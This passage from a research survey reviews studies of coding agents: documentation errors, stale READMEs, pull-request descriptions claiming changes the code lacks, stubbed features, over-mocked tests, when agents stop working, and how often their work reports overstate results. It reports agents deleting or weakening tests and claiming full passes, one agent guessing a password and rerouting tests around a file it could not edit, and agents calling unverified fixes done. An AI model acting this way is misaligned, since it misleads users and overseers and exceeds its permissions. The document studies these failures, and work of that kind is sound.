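Only some of these errors overstate what the software does. The 48 omissions understate it, because the documentation leaves out something the software has. Baek and colleagues did not count how many of the other errors were overstatements.

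The total also depends heavily on two projects. Ollama, which runs language models on a user's own computer, accounted for 120 of the errors, and AutoGPT, a platform for building AI agents, accounted for another 75. The other four projects had 49 between them. The study did not examine whether coding agents wrote the faulty text. Maintainers of Linux, Spring Boot and TensorFlow confirmed all 44 errors that Baek and colleagues reported to them. The maintainers of Ollama and AutoGPT had not replied.

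Only 16 of the 244 errors were in a project's main README. The rest were in guides, tutorials and other documents. Nobody knows how many errors READU missed, because finding out would require a complete list of the errors in all 6,000 commits.

Baek and colleagues also tried Mini-SWE-agent, a simple general-purpose agent using the same language model as READU. It found only 63 errors, but READU and a commercial code-review tool had both missed 34 of them. Most of those 34 were usage instructions that didn't work, which the agent could often discover by running them. This is some evidence that even a careful reading of documentation and code can't replace running the software.

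### README updates that developers overlooked

An outdated README can waste a lot of time. In February 2023, a change at YouTube broke youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos. Its developers fixed the fault the next day but did not publish a new release. The README still listed `youtube-dl -U` as the way to update, but running that command only told users they already had the latest version. Over the next three and a half months, the project received 670 problem reports, and 518 of them were about this fault.

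In *Does My README File Need To Be Updated?*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2026) use this case to argue for checking the README with every pull request. They built a tool that reads a pull request and predicts which parts of the README the change makes wrong.

They ran the tool on all 167,580 pull requests in the history of 20 projects. It flagged 1,832 that seemed to need a README update and had been closed without one. In 425 of those cases, somebody edited the predicted section within the next month, which might mean that they had noticed the omission. The researchers checked 163 of the 425 by hand:

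- In 25 cases, the later edit made the update that the tool had recommended.
- In 10 cases, the recommendation was right but the README was still outdated.
- In the other 128, the later edit had nothing to do with the pull request.

The first two groups make up 21.5% of the sample. A later edit doesn't prove that the earlier pull request had required it, so the strictest count includes only the 10 cases, or 6.1%. Both figures cover only cases already selected by the tool and the one-month rule, so neither is the share of all pull requests that leave a README outdated.

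The one-month rule also excludes errors that nobody fixed. A maintainer of JabRef, a reference manager, reviewed eight recommendations for that project and agreed with six, but two of those six had no matching edit in the following month. That is one person's view of a few cases, but it suggests that the 425 don't include some real omissions.

### Pull requests that describe missing changes

When an agent opens a pull request, it usually writes the description too. This description is easier to check than most work reports because GitHub stores it beside the code it describes. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, January 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents and flagged 406 (1.7%) whose descriptions matched the code poorly.

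Each pull request description gets a simple score with three parts. The largest, worth 40%, compares the types of file the description mentions with the types that changed, so a description that mentions tests loses points if no test file changed. The other two compare the description's length with the size of the change, and its wording with the type of task.

Gong and colleagues labelled 600 pull requests by hand and found that the score had flagged only 55% of the mismatched ones. About 74% of its flags were correct. If both rates held for the whole collection, the true share of mismatches would be about 2.4%. This is a rough correction, because the researchers chose the 600 to cover the full range of scores rather than at random.

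Gong and colleagues classified 432 pull requests whose descriptions people had judged to be partly or completely mismatched with the code. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes that the code did not contain, which the researchers call "phantom changes". Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% had generic or placeholder text. The 45.4% applies only to pull requests already judged mismatched, so phantom changes are the most common fault but still rare overall.

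Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the 406 flagged pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the rest. Much of the gap comes from GitHub Copilot, which produced 234 of the 406. Maintainers accepted only 3.4% of those. Some of Copilot's descriptions were probably plans for work that it never finished, because Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for changes that contain no code and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Maintainers would reject an empty change even if its description were honest, so the lower acceptance rate may not mean that they notice false descriptions.

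Based on the study's figures, the other four agents together had about 62% of their flagged pull requests accepted, compared with 82% of the rest. That difference is clear but much smaller than the headline gap of 52 percentage points. The link between poor descriptions and rejection remained when the researchers controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change.

### Why a similarity score can miss an absent feature

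In two other studies, agents' descriptions look about as good as human ones. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) examined accepted pull requests, 24,014 by agents and 5,081 by people. It used a model called CodeBERT to turn each description and each code change into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for texts with similar content. It then scored how closely each description's embedding matched that of its code change, with a score near 1 meaning that the two were nearly alike. The average score was 0.936 for agents and 0.929 for people.

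Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that agents scored higher than people at describing individual commits (0.72 against 0.68) and slightly lower at summarising a whole pull request (0.86 against 0.88). The pull request score compares the description with the commit messages, not with the code. An agent that falsely claimed to have added PDF export in both the description and the commit messages would therefore score higher than one that made the claim in only one of them.

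These results are compatible with those of Gong and colleagues. A problem in about 2% of pull requests would hardly change an average, and Ogenrwot and Businge left out rejected pull requests, where mismatches are more common. More importantly, a similarity score measures whether two texts are about the same things, not whether every statement in one of them is true.

A simplified calculation shows the difference. Suppose an agent's description of the invoicing program lists customer records, tax rates, invoice numbers, search and PDF export, and the code contains only the first four. Give each text five numbers, one for each feature, with a 1 if the feature appears and a 0 if it doesn't. The description becomes (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and the code (1, 1, 1, 1, 0). The usual measure, cosine similarity, multiplies the numbers in matching positions, adds the results and divides by the lengths of the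 two lists:

4 / (√5 × √4) ≈ 0.89

If the description listed 20 features and one was missing, the score would be 0.97. A false claim is therefore harder to notice in a longer list.

A stub makes the score more misleading. If the code contains an `export_pdf` function that only returns `True`, the words "export" and "PDF" appear in both the description and the code. The last number for the code becomes 1, and the score rises to a perfect 1.0. An accurate description that left out PDF export because it didn't work yet would score only 0.89.

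Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, which don't correspond neatly to features. They condense a whole text into one summary, so a single false item among many true ones may change the score very little. The scores are also close together, with half of the agents' scores in Ogenrwot and Businge's study between 0.914 and 0.961. They don't seem to have published the score for a description paired with an unrelated change, which would show how low a bad match scores. Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge that their own scores may not fully capture factual correctness.

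The score that Gong and colleagues used could also miss the stub, because a pull request whose description listed PDF export and tests would change both the code and a test file, as described. The 1.7% is therefore better evidence of how often descriptions are obviously wrong than of how often a described feature is only a stub.

### Features that the code does not provide

The closest measurement of claimed but missing features comes from *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared descriptions with code for 17,030 tools that AI agents use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect a language model to outside tools, such as a calendar or a database. The model chooses a tool from its description and can't see the code.

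The study used a language model to compare each tool's description with its code. Because a model's answer can depend on how a question is worded, the study asked it once whether the description matched the code and once to look for mismatches, and had it reconsider when the answers disagreed. The model classified 1,907 tools (11.2%) as inconsistent with their descriptions. The most common fault, found in 35.4% of those tools and about 4% of all tools, was a description of something the code did not do. For example, the description of one tool for trading on a financial exchange said it would ask for the user's approval before placing an order, but its code placed the order immediately.

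The 4% may be too high. In a test on 400 real examples, the method wrongly flagged 8 of 203 accurate descriptions. If that rate held across all 17,030 descriptions, most of which were accurate, about a third of the 1,907 flags would be false alarms. Shi and colleagues did not establish which tools AI had written, and their method only reads the code. Still, this is the right kind of claim to check, and a comparison of file paths or similarity scores would have missed the trading tool.

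No published study seems to have tested whether the features listed in the READMEs of agent-written projects work. The nearest studies measure other things. *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (Hora, Montandon and Petrillo, 2026) examined 335 repositories whose developers call them "vibe-coded", meaning that they described what they wanted to an AI tool and reviewed little or none of the code. It found test files in 52.8% of these projects, compared with 57.0% of similar projects on GitHub. Among projects created in October and November 2026, the share was 72.2%. The study did not assess what the tests covered.

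*Repository and Issue Characteristics of Early GenAI Adopters on GitHub* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 repositories set up for AI coding tools with 100 similar ones that were not. The READMEs in the first group were longer and had more code examples for their length. Longer READMEs give readers more statements to rely on, but the researchers did not check whether the statements were true or whether AI had written them.

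This gap is understandable, because testing features takes much more work than looking up paths. Somebody has to get each project working, decide what a line such as "supports PDF export" should mean, and write a test for it. A program could check 41,090 paths, but every feature would need the judgement of a person, or at least a careful agent. A smaller study still seems feasible. Vangala and colleagues ran 300 generated projects on clean machines, and testing even five README features in each would give the first direct estimate of how many such features work.

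## Recurring failures in agent-built applications and the tests that miss them

DAPLab's *why vibe coding fails and how to fix it* (2026) catalogues the ways features fail in applications built by agents. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, published it in January as part of a short blog series. Its researchers built more than 15 applications with five tools: Claude and Cline, both running Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Cursor, Replit and V0. They added features one request at a time, as users normally do, recorded every failure from small display faults to crashes, and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns. The last column of the table is an inference from the examples.

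| Pattern | DAPLab's example | What the user would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Display that doesn't match the request | A calendar shows its days in one vertical line instead of a grid | The fault itself |
| Inconsistent state | Dragging a task down a to-do list leaves the list in the wrong order | The fault itself |
| Wrong business rules | A shop applies a discount to single items instead of the whole order | A plausible but wrong price |
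| Database errors | A program looks up a ticket by the wrong one of its two ID numbers | A ticket that doesn't update |
| Failed calls to outside services | An app uses a placeholder instead of a real access key | A prewritten text in place of a result |
| Security holes | An assistant answers ordinary users from administrators' private code | Probably nothing |
| Repeated code | Two functions contain the same setup code | Nothing |
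| Poor awareness of the codebase | An agent writes its own version of an algorithm that a library provides | Nothing |
| Errors hidden from the user | A failed request leaves "Generating…" on the screen | A wait with no explanation |

DAPLab names error handling and business rules as the most serious and common problems, but doesn't report how many failures fit each pattern or what share of the features worked. Its catalogue therefore shows how features fail, but not how often. The tests date from November 2025, and all the tools now have newer models.

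### Failures that look like success

Two of the examples involve a journal app with a button that should produce a short AI summary of the day's entry. In one, the agent needed an access key for an AI service and made up a placeholder instead of asking the user for a real key. Every call to the service fails, and the app shows a prewritten summary that begins "Today was a good day". In the other, the code catches the error and writes it to the browser's developer console, where few users would look, while the screen shows "Generating…" forever.

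The prewritten summary is harder to notice than the stubbed PDF export in the invoicing program, because it looks like a result. Someone who tries the button once, after a good day, would think it works, but trying it on two very different entries would expose the fault.

Wrong business rules can be just as hard to see. In DAPLab's shop, orders over $40 should get 10% off, but the agent's code discounts only items that cost more than $40. Two $25 items should cost $45 together, but the code charges $50. A single $50 item costs $45 under either rule, so a test with only one item would pass.

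An agent may also change a feature in one place but not in another that needs the same change. DAPLab reports that this gets worse as the number of files grows, but gives no figures. In the invoicing program, for example, an agent might add a new tax to the on-screen invoice but leave it out of the PDF.

Many people who use these tools can't read the code, so they have only the interface to go by. This is a more important difference from traditional programming than the one DAPLab draws between these silent bugs and traditional ones, which cause crashes and red error messages. People have always written programs that quietly give wrong answers, and one of the supposedly silent bugs, the vertical calendar, is something anyone would notice.

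*FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026), a later and more systematic study from the same lab, gave identical prompts to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable, a commercial app builder. Each built four applications in four stages: a first version, an added feature, a reorganisation of the code and a changed feature. The researchers wrote down what they expected in advance and checked the results by hand. They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every application and at least one from every system.

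Some features existed only on the screen. The task boards by Claude and DeepSeek had an archive area labelled "Move a card here to set aside", but dropping a card there did nothing. In other cases, the systems undid earlier work while carrying out a later request. All three systems' boards had a rule against moving a task straight from "not started" to "finished", but lost it when the systems turned them into whiteboards.

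Vir and colleagues built a tool for finding such faults. The user selects parts of the interface and states how they should affect each other, for example that applying a promotional code must change both the displayed total and the saved one. The tool then traces the data through the code without running it. In the researchers' example, the code calculates the new total and displays "Discount applied!", but neither shows nor saves the total. The tool found all 30 faults the researchers planted, while the best general-purpose model found 26. However, the planted faults all broke rules that the tool can express, and only 11 of the 23 natural failures could be fully described by such rules.

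### A payment function that never retries

An agent's own tests can miss such failures even if the agent runs them all. Suppose a payment function should try up to three times when the bank's server times out. An agent writes this function and test:

```python
def charge(bank, card, amount):
    try:
        return bank.authorize(card, amount)
    except TimeoutError:
        return False

def test_charge():
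    bank = Mock()
    bank.authorize.return_value = True
    assert charge(bank, "card-7", 80) is True
```

The function attempts the payment once and does not retry after a timeout. The test uses a mock bank that approves every payment, so no timeout occurs and the test passes, as it would if the function contained only `return True`.

A coverage report would show that the test never reaches `return False`. But the agent could deal with this by adding a second test, in which the mock always times out and the function has to return `False`. Every line would then run and both tests would pass, with the retry still missing. A test that exposes the fault has to start from the requirement:

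```python
def test_retry_after_timeout():
    bank = Mock()
    bank.authorize.side_effect = [TimeoutError(), True]
    assert charge(bank, "card-7", 80) is True
```

This mock times out once and then approves. The function returns `False` after the timeout, so the test fails.

Even the better test doesn't check how the real bank behaves. The bank might signal a timeout with a different error that the function doesn't catch. It might also take the money just before the connection fails, so a retry could charge the customer twice. Only a test against the bank's own system, or a good imitation of it, would find these problems.

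*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes test writing, describes a test GPT-5.4 wrote for a function that processes incoming mail in paperless-ngx, a document manager. The test used a mailbox where every message had already been seen, so the correct behaviour was to do nothing. It still passed when the benchmark replaced the whole function with `return 0`. The reference test uses unread messages and fails if the function doesn't mark them as read.

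*VerifierBench* (2026) calls a similar habit "confirmatory self-testing". It had agents write checkers for other agents' solutions, and some checkers rejected valid work because they enforced rules that the task didn't justify. In eight of 16 cases, the agent had tested its checker only on solutions that the rule happened to allow, so more tests of the same sort would not have helped.

### How often mocks hide missing behaviour

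*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* examined over 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 repositories and found that agents add mocks more often than people do. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of agent commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other commits. The study identified agents by the names recorded in commits, so the other commits probably include some undeclared agent work, and the true gap may be larger.

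The study also found that people used a wider variety of stand-ins than agents did, including many fakes, which are simplified but working versions of a component. A fake bank that kept account balances could reveal a double charge that a mock approving everything would miss.

Mocks can also run without matching the behaviour they should imitate. In a study by Ning and colleagues, three agents using DeepSeek-v4-pro wrote the missing mocks for a set of tests, and about 86% of the finished Python test cases passed. But only 54% of the mocks' prepared answers, and 48% of the checks on how the program called them, matched the reference tests. In Java, those two figures were 71% and 76%. Extra time helped the agents produce tests that ran, but didn't make the mocks more accurate.

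Some of these mismatches may be harmless, because more than one mock can be reasonable. The agents also had a difficult task, since the researchers had removed the real components from the folder. Still, a passing test was weak evidence that its mocks were right.

Gao found agents that had tested a simulation instead of the real code. Gao searched 2,283 recorded bug repairs, found 35 possible cases, and examined five closely. In all five, the agent's test script passed on the repaired code but also on the original code, which still had the bug. None of the five repairs worked when Gao ran the real code. Two of the agents submitted their repair after the simulation succeeded, and the other three ran out of budget. Gao selected these cases for study, so they don't show how common the problem is. They do suggest an easy check, which is to confirm that a new test fails on the old code.

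### When agents decide to stop

Studies from late 2026 suggest that agents often check their work a great deal, at least when repairing bugs, so too little checking may not explain why they leave work unfinished.

Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, replayed about 6,000 runs by eight open models on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real issues in Python projects. They scored the code at each point with hidden tests. For evidence the agent itself could see, they used a passing self-test, which means that the agent ran the project's tests after changing the code and the output reported passes and no failures.

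After its first passing self-test, the model Qwen3.6-27B ran another 18 commands, which made up 42% of the cost of those runs in one harness and 66% in another. In 80–87% of the runs in the first harness, it then submitted the same code that had first passed. Stopping after two passes on unchanged code would have saved 23% of the cost and reduced the share of issues solved by one percentage point, although the data do not rule out a loss of more than two points.

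Yang and colleagues break the loss from stopping early into three parts:

loss = r × u × δ

Here r is the share of runs that the rule stops, u is the share of those in which the agent would have changed its code later, and δ is the net share of those changes that turn a wrong answer into a right one. Suppose a rule stops 80% of runs, the agent would have changed its code in 10% of those, and δ is 10%. The loss is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.8 percentage points. If the agent would have changed its code in 40% of the stopped runs, the loss is 3.2 points. In the two harnesses, later changes occurred in roughly 10% and 40% of the stopped runs. For one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, δ was negative, meaning its later changes broke more code than they repaired.

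Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, found the same tendency in newer commercial models. In successful runs, a median of 54% of Claude Haiku 5.5's steps and 36% of GPT-6 Luna's came after the code was already correct. In the settings that Cim and colleagues analysed in detail, tests and other checks made up 48–63% of these extra steps. In 1–8% of the runs that reached correct code, the agent later broke it and submitted the broken version. The agents could not know that their code already passed the hidden tests.

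An agent's own tests can be a poor guide to whether its code works. *FeatureArc* (2026) has agents add features to a project in stages. When an agent's last run of its own tests passed, the new feature passed the hidden tests only 52.7% of the time, or 24.5% if the previous stage had failed. BOBA-Bench, which also uses successive requests, calls features that fail despite passing the agent's tests "silent misses". When *FeatureArc* compared attempts at the same stage of the same task, those with passing self-tests succeeded 52.9% of the time and those with failing ones 47.9%.

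Agents often submit work even when they haven't solved the task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes Mehta's analysis of 1,750 runs on 50 tasks, in which one model submitted its work every time but solved 44% of the tasks.

Gao proposes a stricter standard for evidence of completion. The test must have run, the result must come from the operation in question, and the pass must apply to the final version of the code. In one of Gao's runs, the agent's edit to Django stopped the tests from starting, so neither of the two required tests ran. The agent still reported the bug as fixed.

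In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined how agents behave when they can't finish a task. They added obstacles, such as read-only source code, to 102 solvable repair tasks and ran eight models on them with a limit of 80 steps. They also defined when an agent had enough evidence to know that it needed help. For code the agent had no permission to change, this evidence was a refused edit plus proof of who owned the file, or a refused attempt to change the file's permissions.

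In 98.6% of the runs that needed outside help, agents gathered enough evidence, taking seven or eight steps on average. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and a third of the runs continued to the limit. One agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash tried to guess a password, then changed the test configuration so the tests would run substitute code instead of the file it couldn't edit.

More often, an agent can write a repair but can't run the project's tests. When Chen and colleagues made those tests unreadable, agents could still submit their work and mark it as unverified, but they did so in only 12.1% of runs. In many of the other runs, they may have relied on their own tests or never tried to open the project's. The researchers could settle only 54 of the study's 5,674 claims that a repair was verified (the record supported 37 and contradicted 17), so the share of false claims is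 unknown.

### Proposed causes

A popular explanation for why agents call unfinished work finished is that training rewards them for passing checks. Chen and colleagues blame training for agents' persistence, but did not test this. In the closest experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a model on its own runs, cut off after the second passing self-test. Over six training runs, this reduced costs by 30% and the share of issues solved by 1.2 percentage points, whereas ordinary training on the model's runs did not reduce costs. Training can therefore change when an agent stops, but the experiment doesn't show that the companies' training makes agents call unfinished work finished. That explanation is plausible but remains a conjecture.

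Examples of agents weakening or deleting tests are easy to find. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes an agent that replaced a check for the value 5 with one that accepts almost any value. It also deleted a test that it couldn't repair and reported a 100% pass rate for the rest. An agent rewarded for passing tests might well do this, but the behaviour is also consistent with the paper's explanation that the agent didn't know what the tests were meant to protect.

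The evidence that agents lose context in long tasks is also indirect. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) includes "memory defects" among its three causes of security holes. Two researchers labelled how each hole had arisen after reading the code and its history. Their labels agreed well, but they could both be wrong about the cause. The rules that disappeared from the applications by Vir and colleagues may not be better evidence, because those projects went through only four stages. The agents may still have had the earlier rule in front of them and misunderstood how the new request affected it. Giving agents the same request after short and long histories would test whether lost context is the cause.

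Vague requests must cause some failures, because an agent can't follow a rule nobody has told it. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) argues, without experimental evidence, that a change can follow the prompt, pass every test and still break an unwritten business rule. But vague requests can't explain every failure. DAPLab found that agents often misunderstood rules the user had stated, such as pricing rules, and *FeatureArc* reports that self-tests aimed at every stated criterion still missed what the specification asked for. The Matrix standard also spells out the authorisation checks that were missing from Cloudflare's Matrix server.

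The fourth proposed cause, lack of access to the real service, has somewhat better support. In Matter's student study of installation agents, the researcher deliberately made a package unavailable, and the agents usually wrote a stub for it. The experiment was small and tested packages rather than services, but the placeholder key in the journal app looks like the same response to a missing service.

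*CUA-SWE* (2026) looked at whether agents returned to the running application after their last edit. Agents that returned succeeded on 45.8% of web tasks, compared with 5.7% for those that didn't, and on 83.7% of mobile tasks, compared with 10.6%. For games the difference was small, at 16.6% against 12.8%. These are only associations, and broken applications may explain some of the gap, since an agent can't check the interface of an application that won't start.

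It also matters whether the agent has an acceptable way to say it is stuck. Chen and colleagues ran each task with and without a tool for handing the problem to a person, and instructions for using it. When agents needed outside help, the tool cut the share of runs that continued to the limit from about a third to 7%. This is good experimental evidence, but mostly about wasted effort. When agents could write a repair but couldn't read the project's tests, the share that ended by asking for help or marking the work as unverified rose only from 12.1% to 14.8%.

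## Work reports: how often agents say more than their records show

When Chen and colleagues put obstacles in agents' way, they could settle too few of the agents' claims to say how often such claims are false. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, come much closer to an answer. They compared agents' work reports from real programming sessions with the records of those sessions, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. (*Done, But Still Working*, whose first author is also called Yang, is a separate study.)

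The study calls a claim unfaithful if the records contradict it or if it goes further than they support. In one session, a user reported that a program's database tables were missing. The agent added calls to the code that creates the tables and reported that the tables would now exist before anything needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent had made the edit it described, but the table-creating code discarded any block of instructions that began with a comment, and every block did.

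### Two samples for two questions

The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding-agent logs that developers agreed to share. Yang and colleagues drew two samples from it, one to identify the kinds of wrong claims and the other to measure how often they occur.

For the first, they started from 1,221 complaints about inaccurate reports identified in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. That left 395 claims, of which 339 had records clear enough to classify. Two researchers independently sorted these into eleven types. Their agreement was good, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.76 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

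These admitted cases can't show how often reports are wrong, because they include only claims that users complained about. They may also overrepresent obvious errors, since a user has to notice a mistake before objecting to it, and a missing button is easier to notice than a wrong explanation of a bug.

For the second sample, the researchers chose 500 other sessions at random, to take one report from each. Some sessions had no report, and some reports were outside the study's scope or too unclear to classify, which left 435. The 37.24% figure comes from these 435 reports.

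### Four kinds of unfaithful claim

The table shows how the 339 admitted claims divide into four categories. The percentages add up to slightly more than 100 because a few claims belong to more than one.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Misreported observations: the agent misstates a number, an action or the result of a check | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reports that the list of pending tasks grew from 6 to 14, but it had added four, making 10 |
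| Misattributed evidence: the work or result is real but belongs to something else | 28 (8.3%) | The agent says a fix is "already on that PR", but the pull request had merged over an hour before the fix existed |
| Overstated success: the work covers or achieves less than the agent says | 235 (69.3%) | The agent says all the changes for a new dropdown menu are in place, but two of the page's controls still use text boxes |
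| Faulty technical explanations: the agent states an unproven cause or a wrong rule as fact | 42 (12.4%) | The agent says a tool prints no closing message in a trial run, and the user shows a trial run that printed it |

Overstated success has three types. The most common, with 110 claims, is overstated completeness, where a required part is missing. In one case an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to GitHub and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the main repository, while the user's pull request tracked a branch in a contributor's fork, so the pull request hadn't changed.

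In another 71 claims, the agent promised behaviour that the software did not provide under some conditions. One agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the serious findings. The interface still requested 100 results each time, so the new default had no effect.

In the remaining type, with 56 claims, the agent treats an intermediate result as proof that a feature works. One agent ran a 19-millisecond test of a plugin's startup with a mock and assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the next attempt. The report in the invoicing example, "PDF export implemented, all tests passing", is another example of this mistake.

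Nearly all these examples contain real work, such as an edit, a successful push or a passing test. This makes the false part harder to find, because a reader who checks whether the 225 tests passed will find that they did. Yang and colleagues suggest that a report should include the version it describes, the conditions under which the agent checked it, and what remains unchecked. The agent with the plugin could have reported the 19-millisecond result and added that it hadn't tried the real program.

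After a user challenged a claim, dealing with the problem took a median of three user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent activity. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. These times exclude time the user spent reading or typing, so they don't measure the user's effort. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.9% of messages from other sessions. Some of this dissatisfaction must be frustration with software that didn't work, regardless of what the report had said about it.

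### What counts towards the 37%

In the random sample, one researcher labelled the claims in each report and another checked the labels. They applied these rules:

- A claim is faithful if the records support it for the version and conditions it describes.
- A claim is unfaithful if relevant evidence contradicts it, or if it clearly asserts more than the records establish. The lack of a test is not enough on its own.
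- A claim stays unresolved if the evidence is missing or can't settle what state the work was in.

By these rules, 162 of the 435 reports contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of those, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

Of the 2,356 claims that the researchers could settle in 409 of these reports, about 484, or one in five, were unfaithful. The study doesn't state this total, but the accuracy figures for its detector fit only a number of about that size. Reports with one or two unfaithful claims can account for at most 148 of them, so the 57 reports with three or more must contain at least 336, an average of about six each. About an eighth of the reports therefore contain more than two thirds of the unfaithful claims.

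The 37.24% figure could be too low, because a report counts as clean if the researchers didn't pick out its only doubtful claim or couldn't resolve it. The figure also treats all errors alike, so a wrong number of pending tasks counts as much as a false statement that a fix is running in production, though only the second is likely to do serious harm.

The labels are a weaker point. A second researcher who checks existing labels is less independent than one who labels from scratch, and this sample has no agreement score like the one for the admitted claims. Some cases are a matter of judgement, particularly when a claim is criticised as overstated rather than false.

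It is also unclear how far the 37% figure applies elsewhere. The researchers took one report per session, so each report from a session with many reports was less likely to be selected. They say the result describes their sample and is not an estimate for the whole collection. The developers were early adopters working in public repositories. Tang and colleagues, who used the same collection, report that its sessions date from January to April 2026 and that Claude models wrote 94.9% of the responses Tang and colleagues annotated. The figure therefore mostly describes Claude models from before May 2026.

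This rate is far above the roughly 2% of pull requests whose descriptions clearly didn't match the code in the study by Gong and colleagues. Much of the difference comes from the methods. Gong and colleagues used a rough score, whereas here people checked individual claims, and the average report had about six that they could confirm or refute. A report with five true claims and one false one counts as unfaithful here but would probably pass under Gong and colleagues' score.

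### Checking a report claim by claim

Checking every claim by hand is slow, so Yang and colleagues built a detector called FaithDetector, which uses the model GPT-6 Astra. It works as follows:

1. It receives the complete report and the session's earlier records, including the commands the agent ran and their output. It doesn't see the user's later reaction.
2. It picks out the claims that the records could confirm or contradict.
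3. It compares each one with the records, using the four categories as a guide to what might be wrong.
4. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, and gives the evidence and a reason.

For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the same material with a single question: "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

One report described a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items when the user reaches the bottom, but the code loaded them only when the user pressed a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the difference, while the model given the plain question found no clear unfaithful claims in the agent's summary.

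The first three rows of the table are calculated from the percentages in the study.

| | Plain question | FaithDetector |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unfaithful claims found, of 484 | 289 | 421 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 195 | 63 |
| False alarms, among 1,872 faithful claims | 78 | 42 |
| Macro-F1 | 80.42% | 93.06% |

The last row is the study's main measure. It builds on precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of unfaithful claims found. For FaithDetector these are 90.93% and 86.98%. The F1 score combines them:

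F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 90.93 × 86.98 / (90.93 + 86.98) ≈ 88.91

The same calculation for faithful claims gives 97.21, and macro-F1 is the average of the two, 93.06. The plain question scored 92.93 on faithful claims but only 67.92 on unfaithful ones. Its average of 80.42 overstates its usefulness, because it missed 40% of the unfaithful claims, which a reader would most want to know about.

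The 12.64-point improvement is well beyond what chance would explain (95% confidence interval 9.71 to 15.49), but its cause is unclear. With the plain question, the model wasn't told to go through every claim, and any claim it didn't mention counted as accepted. Asking it to list and check each claim, without the four categories, might have closed much of the gap, but the study didn't test this.

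FaithDetector's score also measures agreement with labels from the team that designed it, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels and the detector may share errors. The labels and the detector disagreed in some cases. In one, a report said that `npm install had created `package-lock.json`. The researchers accepted the claim because the file hadn't existed before the command, which succeeded and normally creates it. FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had checked for the file afterwards.

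This kind of detector would have a good chance of catching the stubbed PDF export, because the records would include its code. It would be less likely to catch the "hello world" example for Anthropic's compiler, because records from the agents' own machines would not contradict a claim that the example worked.

A harness could run such a check before the user sees the report and send any problems back to the agent. Yang and colleagues propose this but haven't tested it. They also warn that agents trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it.

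### Complaints about false reports in 20,574 sessions

Tang and colleagues studied a much larger collection of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, but could detect only problems that developers objected to. The sessions came from SWE-chat and a larger set of chat histories published by other developers. GPT-5.4 searched each session for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or pushed back, and a second pass discarded nearly half of the results as poorly supported. Two experts reviewed 200 of the 16,118 remaining episodes and judged 93% of the sample genuine.

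Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of these episodes, making it the third most common problem after breaking a rule the developer had set (38.33%) and misunderstanding what the developer wanted (26.95%). In one session, a developer asked the agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten items were in place. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error, because the database had no column for it.

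The 22.58% is a share of complaints, not of sessions. It corresponds to about 3,640 episodes, or 18 per 100 sessions, and some sessions had several. In Yang and colleagues' random sample of one report per session, 37 of every 100 reports had an unfaithful claim. The comparison is rough because the two collections only partly overlap, but it suggests that many false or unsupported claims got no objection in the log. Some were too minor to mention. Developers may also have fixed others themselves without telling the agent, or never noticed them.

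Agents seldom corrected themselves without a complaint. Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 1,504 episodes of all kinds, and the agent had corrected itself unprompted in 3% of them. Their method is more likely to pick up episodes with complaints, so the true share of unprompted corrections is probably higher.

The study also reports that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. This is weak evidence that agents were becoming less truthful. When the researchers looked separately at agents built into code editors and agents used from the command line, the increase was not statistically significant in either group. Command-line sessions had a higher share of these complaints (26.66%, against 20.36% in editors) and became more common later in the period, which may explain much of the increase.

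The number of episodes per user message also fell over the same period, so false reports could make up a larger share of episodes without becoming more frequent per message, and may even have become rarer.

### Reports that admit failure

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) audited reports from 75 runs in which coding agents built or improved other agents, such as one that translates scientific papers. The runs used five models in the Codex harness, and 61 ended with a written report. The researchers checked each report against the agent's actions, the files it delivered and the feedback it received during the run.

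| | Building an agent | Improving an agent | Total |
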